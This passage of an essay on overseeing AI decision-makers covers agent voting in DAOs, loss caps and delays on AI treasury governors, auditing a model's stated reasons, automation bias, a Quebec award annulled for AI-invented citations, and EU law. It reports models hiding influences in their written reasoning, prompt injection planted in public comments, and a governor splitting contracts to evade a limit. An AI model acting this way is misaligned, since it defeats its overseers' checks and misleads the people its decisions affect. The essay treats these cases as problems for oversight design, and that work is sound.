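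Members are unlikely to notice, since they adopted agents so they could stop reading proposals. The blind monthly test suggested for the road engineers could also work here, with each member voting on ten random proposals before seeing how her agent voted. The DAO could suspend an agent's right to vote if its owner skipped the test. That would probably reduce participation, but it would also show how many votes a person was still overseeing.

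Some critics want people to keep voting for themselves. *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* accepts Buterin's description of the problem but objects that his agents would interpret people's values when people could express them directly. It proposes secret voting with encrypted ballots, hidden interim results and AI limited to reading. The post deserves little weight as evidence because it promotes a system that nobody has built and appeals to a contested claim that random-number generators respond to world events. But its objection doesn't depend on the system or that claim. People often discover what they think about a proposal by having to decide on it, and an agent trained on their old opinions can't do this for them.

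The proposed system would require seven decisions a day from each participant, which leaves the shortage of attention largely unsolved. Weiss quotes Ali Yahya, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who concluded from ten years of DAOs that "direct democracy is a bad idea".

A DAO could let agents vote on small grants, where a mistake loses little money and the next vote can correct it, and have the members themselves vote on rule changes. Members would then vote less often, but someone would have to decide which proposals count as routine. If the agents decided, a misleading proposal could win their approval and also avoid the members' vote.

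## Legal and technical limits on an AI that decides

A DAO can set a limit in advance that determines which votes are routine, so its members' agents never have to decide this themselves. For example, its payment program could send every proposal that spends more than $5,000 or changes a rule to the members. A misleading proposal might still fool the agents, but it could not get past the program, which checks the amount rather than the proposal's arguments.

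Limits like this restrict how much damage an AI governor's bad decisions can do, though they don't improve the decisions themselves. They work even if nobody has predicted how the governor will fail.

### How much a faulty governor can lose

Suppose an AI governor may release up to $200,000 an hour from a treasury, and it starts paying false claims. If someone notices after five hours and stops it, the treasury has lost at most $1 million. Now suppose payments settle six hours after the governor approves them, and the treasurer can cancel them until then. After five hours every false payment is still pending, so she cancels them all and the treasury loses nothing.

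If the governor can release at most r per hour, each payment waits h hours, and someone cancels d hours after the first bad payment, the loss is at most r × (d − h), or zero if d is less than h.

| Time until someone cancels | Most the treasury can lose with no wait | With a six-hour wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | $1 million | Nothing |
| 9 hours | $1.8 million | $600,000 |
| 60 hours (a weekend) | $12 million | $10.8 million |

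The wait hardly helps if nobody is watching, and thieves can time an attack for when offices are closed. In February 2016, hackers sent false orders to move nearly $1 billion out of the Bangladesh central bank's account in New York. They struck on a Thursday night, just before the Bangladeshi weekend, and stole $81 million.

A clerk who notices false claims should also be able to pause payments herself. If she sees the claims after five hours but needs two more to reach the treasurer, the treasury loses $200,000. The power to pause is fairly safe to share because she can't use it to send money anywhere, though a dishonest clerk could demand a bribe to leave a payment alone. A rule that every paused payment goes to someone else for review within two days would make this harder.

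An hourly cap limits only the speed of the loss. To limit the total, the treasurer can keep most of the money in an account that the governor can't reach. If she transfers $1.5 million at a time and checks the claims before each one, a failure costs at most $1.5 million, even over a long weekend.

### Which failure each limit addresses

| Limit | Failure it mainly addresses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
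| Cap on each decision and on the total | An attacker repeating a trick that works | Harm other than lost money, such as a false finding of fraud |
| Delay before execution | Errors that someone can spot quickly | Errors that take years to appear |
| Automatic halt | A sudden surge of payments, refusals or trades | A slow leak |
| Reserved decisions | A governor with the wrong aims protecting or extending its authority | Reserved decisions that people make on the governor's advice |
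| Appeal to a person | A wrong decision against someone who knows about it | Wrongful payments, and victims who don't appeal |
| Compensation fund | Losses that get past the other limits | A shared error larger than the fund |

The threshold for an automatic halt trades false alarms against missed fraud. Suppose an office approves ten claims of $20,000 on an average day, and its system stops once it has approved 20 in a day. If honest claims arrive independently, they will trigger a false alarm about once in 290 days, which the office can tolerate. But a thief who knows the threshold can add nine false claims to an average day and take $180,000 without triggering it. Somebody also has to read a random sample of approved claims, because a halt can't detect fraud that looks like ordinary business.

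The halt must actually stop the system. Knight Capital's automatic warning emails stopped nothing.

Appeals would protect more people if their results could trigger a halt, which the tribunal rulings against Robodebt never did. A benefits agency could set its system to stop issuing one type of debt as soon as 25 of the first 50 appeals succeed. This would almost certainly happen if appeals succeeded 85% of the time, the rate at which Michigan reversed its computer's fraud findings, but almost never under a sound rule, where perhaps one appeal in five succeeds.

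The right size for a compensation fund depends on the other limits. A fund sized for average losses is likely to run out after a shared error, when the most people need it. If caps and delays limit the losses from any one failure to $1 million, a $1 million fund can repay every victim of that failure. Requiring the operator to refill the fund also gives it a reason to look for errors. Money is a poor remedy for some harms, though, such as months in jail after a wrong bail decision, so a governor with power over such things needs stricter limits on what it can do.

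### When a delay makes the loss worse

The six-hour wait assumes that doing nothing is safe. In a market panic it often isn't.

Suppose a lending platform has lent $80,000 against collateral worth $100,000, and the collateral starts to lose 5% of its value every hour. The platform can recover its money by selling at once, but if it must wait six hours, the collateral will be worth about $73,500, leaving the platform about $6,500 short. Across thousands of loans, these shortfalls could bankrupt the platform, even though the delay was intended to prevent losses.

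A delayed rescue has the same problem. At the pace of the run on Silicon Valley Bank, customers would try to withdraw an average of $10.5 billion during a six-hour wait. A solvent bank in that position may fail before an approved loan arrives. Delaying the withdrawals instead could start a run earlier, because customers who fear that someone will cancel their payments have a reason to withdraw their money first.

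A better rule would let the AI act immediately only where people have limited the possible loss in advance. For example, a central bank could authorise instant loans of up to 80% of the value of certain bonds, with a ceiling for each bank, and delay all other payments. The AI might still lend against a false price, as Mango Markets did, but the ceiling would limit the damage. Someone would have to set the ceiling before a panic, because there would be no time to do it during one.

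### What administrative law can offer

Caps work for money, but many of a governor's decisions have no natural price. Legislatures have long faced a similar problem with expert agencies, which know more than the politicians who created them and may drift from their original purpose. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests that American administrative law, which controls such agencies, could guide delegation to AI. His analysis, which he calls preliminary, is about AI systems that help govern other AI, but most of it applies equally well to the road ministry.

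Caputo begins with limited delegation. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must authorize it very explicitly to decide questions of major importance. Some decisions might stay with people altogether, and his examples include the military use of autonomous AI. The ministry could tell its AI governor to seek the lowest cost per year of road life while keeping tenders open to any qualified firm. It could reserve for itself the choice of auditors and any change to the governor's powers.

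The governor also shouldn't interpret the limits on those powers. Suppose it may award contracts up to $500,000, and it splits an $800,000 road into two contracts of $400,000. Someone else has to decide whether that breaks the rule. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of agencies in 2024, when it ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Caputo presents the ruling as part of a long effort to balance an agency's freedom to use its expertise against the risk that it will misuse that freedom.

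Before an American agency makes a rule, it usually also has to publish a draft and consider public comments, which can reveal facts that the experts didn't know. A driver may know that a road floods every spring. Comments are harder to use when an AI governor makes decisions every minute, so people would have to comment on its principles instead of each award. The comment process would also need safeguards, since one lobbyist could use software to generate 3,000 comments and hide a prompt injection in some of them.

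Agencies must give reasons for their decisions, and courts review those reasons. A judge who knows nothing about asphalt can still check whether the agency looked at all the evidence and explained its choice. Caputo would require AI systems to follow similar procedures, so that people can supervise decisions they couldn't have made themselves.

### Checking a model's reasons

American law requires an agency to give the true reasons for its decision, not a plausible justification it invents later. The analogy between an AI and an agency is weakest here, because a language model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything.

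In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers, by adding hints to exam questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, compared with 39% for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Newer models may disclose such influences more often, but a court can't assume that the reasons a model gives are the ones that determined its decision.

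Human officials also conceal their reasons, or don't know them. Caputo hopes that techniques for examining a model's internal workings, or for monitoring the reasoning it writes, could eventually offer a better guarantee than we get from people. Auditors can already run a simpler check. Suppose the governor's stated reason for choosing Firm A over Firm B is that A had the better drainage plan. An auditor can swap the drainage plans, change nothing else, and run the decision again. If A still wins, its drainage plan probably didn't decide the award.

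An auditor can test why an AI chose option A by exchanging one factor, such as price, with a competing option and running the decision again. Nobody can do this with an official who remembers the first decision. The test may miss a reason if A won on both price and drainage, because either would have been enough and exchanging one changes nothing. The auditor also needs to repeat the test many times, because the same model can give different answers to the same file.

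The usual remedy for inadequate reasons is also a problem when an AI makes the decision. An American court often sends such a decision back for the agency to reconsider. The official who takes it up has read the judgment and may worry about her career. If the ministry returns the file to the same model, it will probably get the same award with better-written reasons. The case should go to a person or a different system, and a legislature would probably have to write that requirement into law.

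### What a reviewer adds

Most rules for AI decisions rely on a person to check those decisions. Psychologists have known for decades that people do this badly. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students who had it were much more likely to miss the problem than those without an aid. They also often followed the aid when it was wrong, even though accurate instruments contradicted it. Researchers call both errors automation bias.

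A reviewer can make the results worse. Suppose an AI arbiter makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer corrects 80 of these, which leaves 120. But if she also overturns 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, she adds 98 errors, for a total of 218. At a 2% error rate, she reduces the number of errors only if the percentage of wrong decisions she corrects is more than 49 times the percentage of correct decisions she overturns, and the required ratio rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

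Errors differ in cost, so counting them isn't enough to judge a reviewer. One who spoils 98 decisions worth $100 each but stops a single fraud of $1 million prevents far more loss than she causes. This suggests giving her the large, unusual or suspicious cases, where her attention is worth most, and auditing only a sample of the rest.

In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges deciding on bail saw a computer's risk assessment in some cases and not in others. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed the trial in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025) and found that the assessment didn't significantly improve the judges' decisions. They also found that the assessment or a language model deciding alone would have done worse than the judges. The evidence comes from one county and seems to conflict with the New York study, in which an algorithm appeared to make better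 decisions than the judges. A court therefore can't assume from results elsewhere that a particular system will improve its judges' decisions, or that the system will decide better without them.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the policy scholar Ben Green, examines 41 such policies and argues that people generally can't do the job these policies give them. Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed system, and that when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the clerk who approved the result. Michigan's case fits his argument well, because its investigators approved many fraud findings that the state later reversed.

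Green would keep people in these decisions, but he wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public can accept or reject the plan. That seems right, and an agency could get some of the evidence with little effort by planting errors in the files its reviewers check. Green's requirement would be harder to apply to rare decisions, such as a bank rescue, because the reviewers would have almost no cases to practise on.

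### An award with invented law

In April 2026, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award because the arbitrator had apparently relied far too much on AI-generated reasoning. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), it was the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award for this reason.

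The operator of an adult care home claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for a period when it had offered places but received no payment. Their agreement required written notice of a dispute within 90 days. The health authority had refused to pay in 2021, and the notice came in August 2024. An arbitrator, whom the parties had to choose from a list of ten, held a half-day hearing and dismissed the claim as too late.

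The arbitrator's award cited one scholarly article, three court decisions and one earlier arbitral award to support his legal analysis, but none of them existed. The reference numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases. The health authority argued that expert evidence was needed to conclude that he had used AI. The judge, Martin Sheehan, disagreed, because a civil court needs only to find that something is more likely than not. He concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to check the result.

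The arbitrator may well have been right about the deadline. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement in a construction contract, and Sheehan rejected the care home's argument that the deadline violated public policy. A Quebec court can't annul an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong, even if the decision is "surprising" or legally weak. Sheehan annulled this one because the parties had chosen a particular person to decide, and the Quebec Superior Court found that the arbitrator probably hadn't done so. Sheehan told them to pick a new arbitrator within 60 days.

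One of his arguments also applies to careful users of AI. He quoted an earlier judgment, which observed that people often discover a first impression is wrong only when they try to write down reasons for it. An arbitrator who edits a fluent AI draft doesn't have to write out her own reasons, so she may check every citation and still miss a flaw she would have found by writing the argument herself.

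The evidence that the arbitrator delegated his decision to AI is less conclusive than it looks, because he might have decided the case himself and then used AI to find supporting cases. Sheehan considered it enough that proper checking might have led the arbitrator to reconsider. Sheehan added that AI can legitimately help with research or drafting, and that an award with a minor false citation might survive.

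The ruling will be hard to apply to better software. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too much on AI without an obvious sign such as an invented case. An arbitrator who signs an award written by a model without reading it will leave no such sign if all the citations are real. Keeping a record of every draft and instruction would help, but it conflicts with the secrecy of an arbitrator's deliberations, which Sheehan gave as another reason not to delegate. A sealed record that only a court could open might satisfy both concerns.

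### When the parties choose AI

The Quebec ruling protects parties who agreed that a person would decide their dispute, but the roofer and the builder chose the American Arbitration Association's AI process. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* points out that parties are free to entrust some or all of the decision to AI, and that they would then have very little room to challenge the award on the ground that AI was used. Their consent therefore makes the award harder to overturn, even if it is a bad one.

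Consent may not be enough in every country. Lisa Richman and Jessica Sabbath, lawyers who commented on the AI Arbitrator in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, say that France and the United Arab Emirates require a human arbitrator by law. The association's process includes one, but they note that if that person reviewed all the evidence, much of the saving might be lost.

Antoine Smiley and Eugenie Rogers, two other contributors to the same report, suggest limiting the losses from errors by having AI give quick interim rulings on routine construction claims up to an agreed sum, with full arbitration available afterwards. The builder would pay the roofer now and could recover the money if a human arbitrator later disagreed, as long as the roofer was still in business and hadn't spent it. For larger sums, a neutral party could hold part of the payment until the time for a challenge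 has passed.

### The rules in Europe

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI by its use and classes systems that help courts interpret facts or apply the law as "high-risk". These systems are allowed, but their suppliers and users must manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight, among other duties. Recital 61, an explanatory passage of the Act, makes clear that the category also covers out-of-court dispute resolution when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. It also states that AI shouldn't replace judges and that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals guide how the Act is interpreted but aren't binding.

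These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, amended the Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment moved the duties' start date for high-risk uses of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The European Commission has published examples of what the high-risk category will cover. The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* lists a system that drafts small-claims decisions as high-risk, with no exemption, because its work is so close to the decision. Software that transcribes hearings or assigns cases to judges by workload falls outside the category. None of the examples involves arbitration, so it is less certain how the Commission would treat a system like the AI Arbitrator.

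In one exempt example, a judge writes her draft first, and the AI then compares it with the file and lists facts she seems not to have addressed, without suggesting what to conclude from them. She has already worked out her own reasons, which reduces the risk of automation bias, and the software can still catch something she forgot. The exemption gives courts a reason to prefer this order, although working this way saves a judge much less time than having the AI write the draft.

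The Act requires suppliers to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on a system. If Green is right, awareness is a weak protection, and a warning won't do much to help an overseer who has two hours to review 300 files.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

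The reach of Article 22 depends largely on the word "solely". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a German company that calculated credit scores and left the lending decision to banks. It ruled that the score could itself be an automated decision if a bank relied on it heavily. By the same logic, a decision might still fall under Article 22 if the treasurer who signs it off spends only 24 seconds on each payment. In 2025 the court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated decision. A supplier would struggle to comply if its model gave only a convincing account of its reasons, which might not be the real ones.

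Both laws leave gaps where some of the largest sums are at stake. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include public procurement. The GDPR protects individuals, so a company that loses a tender can't rely on Article 22. An AI that awards $400 million in road contracts could therefore face fewer AI-specific rules than one that drafts the ruling on a tiler's $3,000 claim.

Ordinary procurement law fills part of the gap. For larger contracts, EU rules generally require a public body to wait at least ten days between announcing the winner and signing the contract, so that losing bidders can object. This combination of delay and appeal would work just as well if an AI had chosen the winner. But an authority may skip the wait when only one firm has bid, so contracts like Albania's many single-bid ones could go without this protection.
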